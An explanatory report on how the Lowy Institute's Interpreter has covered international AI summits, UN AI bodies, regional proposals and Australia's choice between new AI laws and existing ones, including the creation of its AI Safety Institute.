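# The Lowy Institute on international AI summits and regulation

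## The Lowy Institute, The Interpreter and the forums they cover

The Lowy Institute is a think tank in Sydney, Australia, that studies international affairs. The businessman Frank Lowy founded it in April 2003. In his founder's statement, Lowy recalls that the world's newspapers mentioned Australia only for shark attacks, bushfires and tennis players. The institute was meant to give the country a bigger voice. Since 2023 its daily online publication, The Interpreter, has carried articles on how governments should handle artificial intelligence. They cover the international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, European and American rules, the dangers of the most capable models, and what a country of Australia's size can do about these issues.

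The Institute is small by world standards. On Think Tanks' *Think tank to watch 2025* lists a staff of 32, compared with an average of 19 for Australian think tanks and 87 worldwide. It is a non-profit company with charitable purposes. Lowy's gift paid for all of its early work and, according to the Lowy Institute's *Funding support* page, the family still makes a significant donation every year. Other money comes from companies, foundations and the Australian government, which pays for projects such as a map of aid to the Pacific and a dialogue with China. None of the government-funded projects on that page concerns AI, which matters because a good part of the Institute's AI writing advises the same government.

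AI is a modest part of the Lowy Institute's own research. The Institute's *Research Overview* describes eight areas of work, most of them regions or branches of economics, and mentions AI in only one, the Transnational Challenges Program. That program also covers terrorism, disinformation and foreign interference, and its current projects are mostly about extremism and threats to democracy. In November 2026, nobody on the Institute's staff list gave AI governance as a specialty; the closest specialties listed were "digital technology", "digital economy" and "technology competition".

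The AI articles come mainly through The Interpreter, which works quite differently from a research program. Sam Roggeveen was its founding editor, from 2007 to 2014 according to the Institute for Regional Security, and Daniel Flitton and Clare Caldwell edit it now. The Interpreter takes pitches from outside analysts as well as staff. Drafts can be up to 850 words and should read like newspaper opinion pieces, written for people who follow world affairs but may not know the subject. The editors value "a distinctive, original point of view" and ask for hyperlinks instead of footnotes. They also reserve the right to choose the headline, so a title such as "AI danger is no longer a myth – it's called Mythos" may be an editor's wording rather than the writer's.

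The Institute publishes its research under other labels: the annual poll of Australian opinion, the Lowy Institute Papers (short books from Penguin) and policy briefs. Online, research and Interpreter articles can appear together. The Institute's *Digital Disruption* page, for instance, lists a policy brief on digital threats to democracy alongside Interpreter articles on election deepfakes and the EU's AI Act, with only a small label to tell them apart.

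An 850-word article can make an argument, but it has little room for evidence, which limits how much weight its claims deserve. Each article gives its author's view, and together they don't add up to a Lowy Institute position on AI. In December 2025, for example, Tim Ayres, the Australian industry minister, launched the government's National AI Plan with a speech at the Institute. The next day The Interpreter ran *Australia bets on old laws to manage new AI risks*, in which the Canberra consultant Ian Gribble called the speech "polished, principled and politically coherent" but criticised the plan.

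### The forums and their vocabulary

The British government called the first of the summits to discuss *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), quoted the definition then in use, which covers models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition refers to "today's" models, it sets no fixed threshold, and the models that worried ministers in 2023 have since dropped out of it and been replaced by much stronger ones. The risks up for discussion ranged from deepfakes that erode trust in what people see online to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across fields.

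Four summits have followed one another since then, with a fifth to come, and the United Nations has opened a track of its own.

| Forum | Host | Date | Australia and the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | Signed the Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the UK | 21–22 May 2024 | Signed the Seoul Declaration |
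| AI Action Summit, Paris | France | 10–11 February 2025 | Signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | February 2026 | Signature of the Delhi Declaration unconfirmed |
| Geneva summit | Switzerland | Planned for 2027 | No text yet |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | United Nations | Created August 2025 | No declaration to sign |
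| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | United Nations | Created August 2025; first sessions set for Geneva (July 2026) and New York (2027) | No declaration to sign |

The Bletchley Declaration is a non-binding statement on the risks and opportunities of AI. Countries agreed to it on the first day of the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts 28 countries and the European Union as signatories; an Interpreter article written that month puts the number at 27. At Bletchley, Australia also joined a smaller group, which did not include China, that agreed to cooperate on testing leading companies' models. The department records that Australia agreed to the Paris summit's statement and sat on the steering committee that prepared the summit's outcomes.

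Mahapatra (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit*, counts around 20 heads of state or government and delegations from more than 110 countries at the New Delhi summit, and describes a declaration that mixes support for innovation with calls for accountability. Neither that account nor *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) lists the signatories.

The summits have grown, and their purpose has changed. Alanoca and Okolo put attendance at about 100 at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi, the first summit people could attend without an invitation. The titles changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact". *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the first change as a shift from focusing exclusively on safety towards getting AI into use. Mahapatra sees the second as a shift towards delivery, with the focus on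 which countries can build AI for their own public services and firms without relying on a few foreign suppliers.

The summits helped to spread *AI safety institutes*, government organisations that test advanced models and research their risks. Some, including Britain's, now have "security" in their name. The United States and the UK set up the first two. By the time of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office would fill the role.

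Australia is one of the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, yet it had no institute of its own when the network began. In April 2025, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) called it the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration that had not met its commitments. That November, the government announced an institute that would open in early 2026 and work alongside existing regulators, according to the law firm HSF Kramer in *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025). By July 2026, an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, was calling it "a national testing capability" (quoted in Weatherall, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, 2026).

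*Middle power* is an older term from diplomacy for a state with diplomatic and economic weight but without the reach of the United States or China. Australians have long used it to describe their own country, and at New Delhi it became a slogan. Alanoca and Okolo write that the summit's rhetoric relied on middle powers and on *AI sovereignty*, a country's ability to build, run and control AI systems without depending on foreign ones. The reasoning, according to Mahapatra, is that most governments cannot outspend the big technology companies on chips, cloud capacity and data centres, but can still invest public money, regulate selectively and build capability with partners.

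The term covers countries in different positions, though. India wants models that it can audit and maintain at home, although Sarvam-M, one of the models showcased at the summit, is adapted from an open model by the French company Mistral. The Interpreter articles mention no comparable programme in Australia, and one of the site's writers rules out a frontier laboratory there because the economy is too small and the leaders are too far ahead.

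### The writers and their subjects

The Interpreter covered AI rules before the first international AI summit. In mid-2023, *Regulating artificial intelligence* by Melinda Rankin discussed the draft AI Act that the European Parliament had just agreed. Rankin was a research fellow at the University of Queensland and an associate director at the accounting firm KPMG. Another article from those months started from the public warning about human extinction that AI experts and industry leaders had signed in May.

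The Bletchley summit prompted two articles in November 2023. The first, by Lydia Khalil, appeared on the Lowy Institute's site on 2 November, while the summit was still under way. Khalil directs the Transnational Challenges Program and is the only member of the Institute's staff among the main writers on the subject. She argued that like-minded democracies should coordinate their rules, in part because the Chinese government was developing its own frameworks and seeking influence over international standards.

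That is a security analyst's approach, and it fits Khalil's career. The Lowy Institute's *Lydia Khalil* profile lists advisory work for the US Department of Defense and the Boston and New York police departments, and a book on the extreme right. AI was a secondary subject for her, and in late 2024 only two of the nine most recent articles on the Institute's list of her work concerned it. Most of the others were about the Middle East or terrorism.

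The second article, *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, was much less enthusiastic about the event. Its subtitle is "Good optics, less substance", and it introduces Khalil as "the Lowy Institute's", which suggests that its writer came from outside the Institute. Khalil wanted a summit to align democracies, while the later article looked for concrete commitments and found almost none in the Declaration.

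In 2024 a columnist, Miah Hammond-Errey, took over the subject. By July, The Interpreter was running the column, "Byte-sized diplomacy", in which Hammond-Errey answered readers' questions. Hammond-Errey runs a consultancy, Strat Futures, and hosts a podcast on technology and security. The Lowy Institute's *Miah Hammond-Errey* profile lists seventeen years in federal government analysis and communications, followed by posts at two other Australian policy institutes.

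The titles on Hammond-Errey's contributor page between September 2024 and February 2025 cover social media for young people, Meta's fact-checking, the emissions of data centres and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The instalment closest to AI governance was *Byte-Sized Diplomacy: The Search for Safe AI*, published on 11 September 2024. It discussed how Australia could improve public trust in AI and what it could contribute to safety efforts abroad, shifting the focus from what happened at a summit to what the Australian government should do.

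Gribble carried this further in two articles in 2025. In the first, on 2 October, Gribble warned that a country that adopts AI built to foreign specifications accepts "an invisible leash". The second was the December critique of the National AI Plan. Gribble is an independent adviser who, according to the Lowy Institute, has more than five decades of experience across defence, government and information technology, including leading four technology businesses. The articles reflect this background in their focus on procurement, standards and the workplace. Gribble expects Australians to lose trust over being "managed by a machine" sooner than over any abstract debate about frontier AI.

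Tom Barber took nearly the opposite view of what deserves attention. Barber is a program manager at the Asia-Pacific Development, Diplomacy & Defence Dialogue, which works on Australian foreign policy, and his Lowy Institute profile lists a master's degree in international security. His article of 24 April 2026, *AI danger is no longer a myth*, starts with Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. It then covers engineered pandemics, nuclear command systems and AGI, and discusses how a country without a frontier laboratory might gain some say over the companies and governments that have one. Two and a half years after the Bletchley summit, the subject had become the models themselves and the terms on which Australia could get access to them.

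### Where the coverage is thin

The Interpreter covered the first summit closely but carried almost nothing on the next two, in Seoul and Paris, and seems to have published no article devoted to either. The two people most likely to write one were Khalil and Hammond-Errey. Khalil published nothing on the site between 17 April and 15 July 2024, a period that includes the Seoul summit. Hammond-Errey wrote about DeepSeek on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened, and had added nothing by early March. The gap matters because Seoul produced the commitment on safety institutes that Australia then took a year and a half to act on, and Paris was where the summits turned away from safety.

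The Interpreter published fifty technology articles between 9 July and early December 2025. Judging by titles and summaries, about six are mainly about rules for AI. Two of these are Gribble's. The other four deal with deepfakes and nuclear weapons, the moral values that rival powers build into AI, and the choices facing the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), first on AI governance and then on autonomous weapons. Eight of the fifty are about minerals such as rare earths, copper and cobalt. No title refers to a summit or to the new UN bodies, although the General Assembly created both bodies that August.

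The count is rough, and a looser definition would include a few more articles, such as one on Albania's AI-generated minister. But it does show that the site treats technology mostly as a matter of trade, war and rivalry with China, and that the design of AI rules is one topic among many. The contributors who write about rules come from security, defence and government consulting more often than from law or computer science, so the articles are stronger on what a policy would mean for Australia's position than on how a model evaluation works or how a statute would be drafted.

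In 2026 another Australian think tank, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which publishes The Strategist, set up an AI and Security Program under David Wroe. Cyber Daily reports in *ASPI launches AI and Security Program to tackle national security challenges* (2026) that the program's remit includes governance and international standards, subjects The Interpreter has left to occasional contributors.

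## Do AI summits and UN processes achieve anything?

The Interpreter's harshest verdict on the Bletchley summit, "Good optics, less substance", came from José-Miguel Bello y Villarino. He is a research fellow at the University of Sydney's law school, according to his Lowy Institute profile.

Bello y Villarino wrote that Britain, the host, had excellent AI research but had delivered little regulation since the European Union (EU) proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Britain didn't want to follow the EU and couldn't influence it. President Joe Biden had upstaged the summit by signing a detailed executive order on AI only a couple of days before. Singapore was working with the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and Japan, South Korea and China didn't need a British model. Australia was "almost alone" in still deferring to London. As evidence, Bello y Villarino cited an Australian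 government discussion paper that gave Britain's initiatives as much space as Canada's, though Canada had done far more.

The Declaration itself committed states only to work together on safe and human-centric AI, and it pointed to existing bodies as the means. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the OECD had its own principles. Bello y Villarino thought the only result that might matter was the separate agreement on testing companies' models, which ten countries and the EU had joined but China had not.

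The comparison with UNESCO is a little unfair. The Declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, which the older texts did not single out, and China endorsed that warning. According to the UK government, every country at the summit also backed a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bello y Villarino passed over this agreement, which was separate from the two documents. The first full edition of the report appeared in January 2025 and another in February 2026. The report is not binding, but governments had no shared assessment of this kind before Bletchley.

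By contrast, Cuéllar (2023), the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, called the two-day summit a major diplomatic achievement in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*. Governments and companies had promised safety tests before release, Britain and the United States had each announced an institute to carry them out, and Bengio's group might grow into a permanent scientific body. Cuéllar put nearly as much weight on the introductions made there, since many of the ministers were the first in their countries to hold a digital portfolio and many of those present had never met before.

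But Cuéllar seems to have confused the Declaration with the commitment to test models before release. He writes that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia signed the testing commitment. None of them is on Bello y Villarino's list, and the UK government records that the attending countries agreed to the Declaration but only "a number of countries" agreed to the testing. An agreement between the United States and its friends is a smaller achievement than one that includes China. Carnegie also had a stake in the result, since by Cuéllar's own account its staff had argued for the scientific panel and the testing commitment, and had advised on the British institute.

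Other observers were also positive, though less enthusiastic. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's cyber security agency, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had moved the world forward "for all the carping". CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* called it a substantive contribution to global AI governance.

The Interpreter's other writers offer the summit less support than one might expect. If the aim was to align democracies, as Lydia Khalil wanted, the testing agreement was the better result, since nearly all its members are democracies. Despite its title, *Big global steps forge a new relationship between tech and society*, Miah Hammond-Errey's review of the following year, does not mention the AI summits (Hammond-Errey, 2024). The progress it describes came from governments, courts and parliaments acting at home: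 the American ruling that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, Australia's Cyber Security Act, and a first round of privacy reform that Hammond-Errey considered too weak.

### Did governments get to test the models?

The promises at Bletchley were weak. According to the UK government's summary, companies would support "appropriate" independent testing of the next version of their models, and governments would build up their own testing "depending on their circumstances". The British institute could ask for access but had no power to demand it.

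The leading laboratories were slow to grant access. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access to its models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute that August, and by the end of the year the British and American institutes had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. By December 2025 the British institute had evaluated more than 30 models. Testing had become a regular practice for at least some of the largest American developers, and Bello y Villarino was right to pick out this agreement as the one to watch.

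The forecast about Biden's order was less accurate. Bello y Villarino expected the order and the EU's legislation to have more direct consequences than anything agreed at Bletchley. That was reasonable in 2023, because the order legally required developers of advanced models that could threaten national security to tell the government about their training runs and hand over test results. The EU's Act did become law, but President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The American institute continued its voluntary testing under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

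Bello y Villarino's article ended by asking about China and the Chinese companies. Part of the answer is that some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run and examine the models. The American institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in September 2025, without needing DeepSeek's permission. The drawback is that everyone else, including people with bad intentions, gets the models at the same time as the testers.

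Testing also leaves open what should happen when a model does badly. According to the UK government, participants at Bletchley discussed some quite radical answers. Governments could presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, and require it to pass through "gates" before release. They could also test models early in training, when stopping is still easy. Several participants thought the voluntary promises would eventually need a basis in law. The summit settled none of these questions and left them to the next hosts, South Korea and France.

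### What Seoul, Paris and New Delhi added

The summit in South Korea took up part of that list. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that sixteen leading companies, including China's Zhipu AI, initially committed to publishing safety frameworks for their frontier models. Each was to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, for example because it could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. If a company could not bring the risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

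That promise is much more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and many companies kept the part that is easy to check, which was publishing a policy. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025. The promise to stop is harder to check because each company chooses its own threshold, judges whether it has reached it, and can rewrite the policy later.

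At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work together on identifying thresholds for severe risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. Common thresholds would have given outsiders a standard to hold AI companies to. Australia was part of this effort, and its government says it agreed to three outcome documents in Seoul, including the ministerial statement. Ministers meant to discuss proposals in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement set no thresholds.

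This is partly because the agenda had begun to broaden. CSIS notes that the hosts in Seoul had already added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to safety, and France put them at the centre of the Paris summit. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement. The United States and Britain refused, for opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

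Whether a country signs a summit statement is a poor guide to how much safety work it does. Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris, but their institutes had done most of the early government testing and continued afterwards. Many of the countries that did sign had never tested a frontier model.

The New Delhi Declaration does not address frontier AI, the original subject of the summit series. The United States and China both signed it. Diplomatic Courier described the summit as another round of non-binding commitments and as evidence that global AI governance has largely stalled. The declaration probably drew wide support because it commits governments to little.

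*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a paper led by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more positive about the summits. It credits them with the Declaration, the companies' commitments in Seoul and Bengio's report, and attributes these results to their unusual format, regular schedule and ability to get specific promises from governments and industry. But it also describes the series as improvised and urges a more settled arrangement. What happened to the thresholds supports that criticism. The summits have no permanent secretariat to carry unfinished work from one to the next, so a project continues only if the next host wants it.

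### Who has to be in the room?

The Bletchley summit included China in the general statement but not in the practical agreement. Whether that was a good choice depends on what one hopes to agree on with Beijing. Benjamin Herscovitch studies Chinese statecraft at the Australian National University and used to be an analyst in the Australian defence department. In *China and the Great Global AI Governance Divide* (2025), an Interpreter article from the month before the Paris summit, he argued that China already had several ways to shape how the world approaches AI.

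One of those ways is to sell products. In an opinion piece in the Bangladesh Post, Herscovitch describes how Chinese technology companies make authoritarian uses of AI seem normal as their share of the world market grows. This doesn't require any government to sign an agreement. An article on surveillance in the Lowy Institute's Interpreter makes the same point about the Asia-Pacific, where software defaults and procurement contracts can settle norms before any parliament has debated them. It proposes that regional groups set principles for facial recognition and similar tools, with Japan, South Korea and Australia in the lead.

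Herscovitch still sees some point in talking to China. Governments disagree about whether AI may be used to profile ethnic groups, but apart from a few rogue actors, nobody wants it to make biological weapons easier to develop or to take over the command of nuclear missiles. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is some evidence for this view. But they agreed to this in a bilateral meeting, so it adds little to the case for large summits.

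China's own ambitions have grown since then. *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift in Chinese diplomacy from infrastructure and technical standards to a broader attempt to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance. *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong, 2026) reports that a Chinese vice minister used a UN meeting in May to promote China's part in shaping UN-led frameworks. Two months later, Xi called for a "just and equitable" global system at an AI conference. *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, published in The Strategist, dismisses the campaign as largely self-serving, a way to catch up on the technology and export illiberal values. Even if that is right, other countries still have to decide what to do about a UN process that most of them want.

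#### What the UN bodies can do

The UN's advantage is its membership. Most of the world's countries were not represented at the Bletchley summit, while all 193 UN members can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's new scientific panel has the narrow job of writing an annual report on what research has found about AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The report must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The panel has no power to inspect models or demand information from companies.

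The panel is close to the permanent scientific body that Cuéllar hoped would grow out of Bletchley, although Bengio's report continues separately. It has met resistance that Bengio's group did not face at the start. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States one of the two against. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the panel will depend heavily on what they choose to publish.

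The Dialogue gives governments, companies and researchers a place to discuss the panel's findings. The founding resolution provides for a co-chairs' summary, followed by consultations on "common understandings" that will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's wider digital agreement. The first session, in Geneva, was never going to produce a treaty, and the process is slow even compared with the summits. But the Dialogue may be the only regular chance for a small country without its own AI testers to hear the evidence and question it.

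#### The regional alternative

Some Interpreter writers favour cooperation among fewer countries. According to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, superpower rivalry has stalled global rules, but regional blocs such as ASEAN are moving fast enough to make lasting rules. *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a Cambridge study of 327 policy documents from ASEAN, the African Union, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the G20, also finds a "third path" beyond superpower rivalry. That label fits ASEAN and the African Union better than APEC and the G20, which both include the United States and China.

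Faiza Saleem (2025) is more cautious about ASEAN. *Which way for ASEAN's AI governance approach?* describes a bloc that works by consensus and voluntary principles and has little power to enforce anything. Its members are at very different stages of AI development. Singapore has a toolkit for testing AI systems, called AI Verify, and Malaysia has a national AI office, while Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos are only beginning to use the technology. Saleem sees three possible futures. The shared principles could develop into common rules, the members could diverge towards European, American or Chinese models, or ASEAN's framework could mix with those models.

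Saleem thinks common rules would require a regional review of how ASEAN members apply the principles, a national AI office in each country, and money and technical help for the poorer ones. The rules would also have to fit with the EU's AI Act and with American and international standards. About 97% of the region's businesses are small or medium-sized, and few of them could afford to comply with several incompatible systems. But a framework designed to fit with all the others would already be a mixture, so the first and last of Saleem's futures may not differ much in practice. The main danger is the drift in between, and a regional review is the easiest way to guard against it.

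A week later Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, proposed a much firmer approach to AI weapons, which are outside the UN panel's remit. *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI* (Ngô 2025) starts from the border fighting between Cambodia and Thailand earlier that year, which ended when the two leaders met. With autonomous weapons on both sides, a clash could go from detection to explosion in seconds, leaving leaders no time to meet. Southeast Asian armies will also import most of these systems, along with their makers' assumptions about when to fire.

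Ngô's agreement would allow some autonomy but prohibit systems that select and strike human targets without further oversight, and it would require a human veto over any lethal action. States would notify one another of tests and set up a hotline for incidents. They would also pause the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years while armies worked out their doctrine. The treaty would take effect once a set number of states had ratified it, so that reluctant members could not hold up the rest. An earlier article on the Lowy Institute's site had proposed only a separate ASEAN code of conduct on military AI, limited to uncontroversial principles.

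It makes sense to try this regionally because a single military power can block agreement in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Those talks go back to 2013, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, and the expert group that leads them works by consensus. The UN secretary-general wanted a binding agreement by 2026. Ngô's proposal avoids the consensus problem, but it may not bind powers outside the region. Its model is the treaty that made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and when Ngô wrote, none of the five recognised nuclear powers had signed the protocol committing them to respect it. An ASEAN agreement could still be worthwhile if it restrained Thailand and Cambodia, where fighting broke out again that December. It would do less in the South China Sea, where China has the strongest navy.

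#### Britain tries again

In November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

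The interesting part is the independent checks, which would extend the idea behind the Bletchley testing agreement to a group that includes China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, the four countries that Cuéllar wrongly thought had signed up in 2023. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States and China could each block the idea. A general statement about human control should be much easier to agree on, but if the Compact contains only that, it will add little to Bletchley.

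Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*), although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Three years earlier, Bello y Villarino complained that Britain kept making ambitious declarations about AI and delivering little at home, and a Compact without a bill would invite the same complaint.

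## Should Australia write new AI laws or rely on existing ones?

The Australian government has changed its position on new AI laws twice since 2024. In January 2024, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it accepted that existing laws were probably inadequate to manage AI's risks. That September it proposed mandatory guardrails, meaning binding duties for high-risk AI. In December 2025 it dropped them and said existing law was enough. By November 2026 it was promising a new law and a regulator to enforce it.

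The ten guardrails would require companies to test high-risk systems, ensure a human can intervene, and give people a way to challenge decisions, among other duties. The government suggested applying the duties to the most capable general-purpose models as well, because nobody can foresee every use of such a model. It could impose the duties by amending existing laws one at a time, passing a framework law to steer the amendments, or passing a single AI Act.

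### The case for new rules

In a column for the Lowy Institute the week after that proposal, Miah Hammond-Errey described Australia as lagging behind the EU, which had adopted its AI Act, and California, where legislators had just passed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models. But Hammond-Errey argued mainly for an Australian AI safety institute that could find problems no existing regulator could handle alone, work with its counterparts abroad, and help a worried public to trust AI. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Hammond-Errey that Australia had a lot to offer, including "a long history of standing up to tech companies".

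As evidence of the worry, Hammond-Errey reported that AI made 64% of Australians nervous and that 80% thought managing its risks was a global priority. The first figure probably comes from the polling firm Ipsos, which regularly asks people in about thirty countries whether AI products make them nervous. The second matches a finding from a nationally representative survey. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* describes that survey, which asked whether preventing catastrophic risks from AI should rank with pandemics and nuclear war. That is easy to agree with, and agreement doesn't show which law a government should pass.

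The question in the Lowy Institute's own poll is harder, because people have to weigh AI's benefits to society against its risks. In 2024, 52% said the risks were greater and 45% said the benefits were. The split is now 64% to 34%, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). The match with Hammond-Errey's 64% is a coincidence. Confidence in AI fell over the period when Australia announced the institute meant to build trust, although few Australians have probably heard of it.

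In October 2025 Ian Gribble argued that developers build choices about privacy, bias, autonomy and control into their AI systems, so a country that buys the systems also gets those choices. He wanted Australia to write its own rules for AI development instead of buying foreign systems and trying to add "Australian values" afterwards. Conffab's *Australia's AI choice* (2025) reprints the central passage of his argument.

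Rules on how to develop a model bind only companies that develop models in Australia or want Australian customers enough to comply. Retraining a model costs much more than turning some users away, and Australia has only about 27 million people, so companies have less reason to comply with such rules than with the country's social media ban for under-16s. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese likes to cite that ban as proof that a small country can set terms for foreign technology companies. The government has more influence as a customer, since it can refuse to buy a system that fails its tests.

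In a December article for the Lowy Institute, Gribble called reliance on existing laws "a structural gamble". Privacy, competition, employment and national security have separate rules, and Gribble complained that the government had not explained who would deal with a risk that cut across all of them. Gribble also warned that a light touch now could mean "regulatory upheaval later". The United States, the EU, Britain and Singapore were accelerating their own regulation, so Australia might end up subject to rules written elsewhere.

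### What the EU and California did

Gribble's claim about other countries was weak even when the article appeared. The British government had not introduced an AI bill, Singapore relied mostly on voluntary testing, and the Trump administration wanted to stop American states from passing AI laws. The EU had a law but was already trying to delay part of it.

The EU's AI Act regulates most systems according to their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. It requires chatbots and deepfakes to be disclosed as AI, and adds no duties for most other uses. General-purpose models have separate rules because they have no single use. Their developers must document them. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, developers must normally also test for severe risks and report serious incidents.

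The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but two weeks before Gribble's December article, the European Commission proposed postponing them. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to delay them until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The part of the Act that most resembles Australia's guardrails is therefore not yet in force.

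California also moved more slowly than Hammond-Errey might have hoped. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety procedures and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it less than three weeks after the column appeared, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns.

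Rules for frontier developers had advanced while rules for high-risk uses had stalled. Australia therefore lost little ground by dropping its guardrails for high-risk uses. It was further behind on rules for frontier developers, which got less attention in the domestic debate.

### Ayres's case for existing law

The industry minister, Tim Ayres, set out the government's reasons in *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*, at the launch of the National AI Plan. He said the plan aims to attract investment, spread the benefits of AI, and keep Australians safe. Most of the speech was about the first two aims. Amazon Web Services was investing A$20 billion in Australian data centres over four years, and the government was putting more than A$460 million into AI-related training, support and advice. The main new safety measure was the AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding.

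Ayres expected criticism for not proposing an AI Act and gave two reasons for the decision. The first was that AI changes by the day, so a "set and forget" law might not keep people safe. The second was that Australia's laws on privacy, intellectual property, workplace safety and consumer protection already apply to AI, and a catch-all law could duplicate them and make it unclear which regulator was responsible. Under the plan, each regulator remains responsible for its own field and gets technical advice from the institute, which also tells ministers where a law needs changing. Ayres gave examples of changes under way, including restrictions on "nudify" apps and a review of guidelines for AI in health care.

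The economist Stephen King had made a similar case the year before in *The Best Way to Regulate AI Might Be Not to Specifically Regulate* (King, 2024). He argued that existing rules cover most potential uses of AI and that it is better to make them work than to build new ones alongside. The argument is good, though limited. A ban on misleading customers applies whether a company misleads them with a brochure or a chatbot, and it still applies when the technology changes.

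Ayres did not mention pressure from Washington. The Strategist had reported in April 2025 that a trade association representing Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk models. The plan also depends on foreign investment in data centres, and the Otago Daily Times' *Australia full speed ahead on AI train* linked the "major reversal" on guardrails to the goal of attracting it. Ministers may well have chosen existing law for the reasons Ayres gave, but they also had a strong commercial reason to do so.

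### Does existing law reach general-purpose models?

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different kinds of harm in mind. If an employer in Australia uses software that rejects older applicants, discrimination law already covers this, and a court can enforce it against the employer. New rules would mainly add a requirement to test the software before it rejects anybody.

Existing law can be slow to stop harm, though. Startup Daily mentions Robodebt, an automated government scheme that sent unlawful welfare debts to hundreds of thousands of people. Existing law eventually ended the scheme, but only after years of harm.

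The gap is wider for general-purpose models. The developer of such a model is usually overseas and sells it for almost any purpose, so no Australian regulator is clearly in charge. A banking regulator can tell a bank how to use a chatbot, but it has no obvious power to make the developer check whether the chatbot's model can break into computers. InnovationAus covered a study in which dozens of surveyed experts found existing regulation "inadequate" for the emerging risks from these models. Startup Daily pointed out that the plan gave the safety institute only guidance and advisory powers, so the institute could not fill the gap by itself.

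### The institute at work, and a change of course

The institute started work in 2026, about two years after Australia promised one in Seoul. ABC News (2026) reported in May that Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, had started as its head. It is part of the industry department and is not an independent regulator. The same month, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes that, according to Legal 500, give it access to their testing methods and to intelligence on the risks of advanced systems. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* page describes memorandums of understanding with frontier laboratories and joint international tests of how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud.

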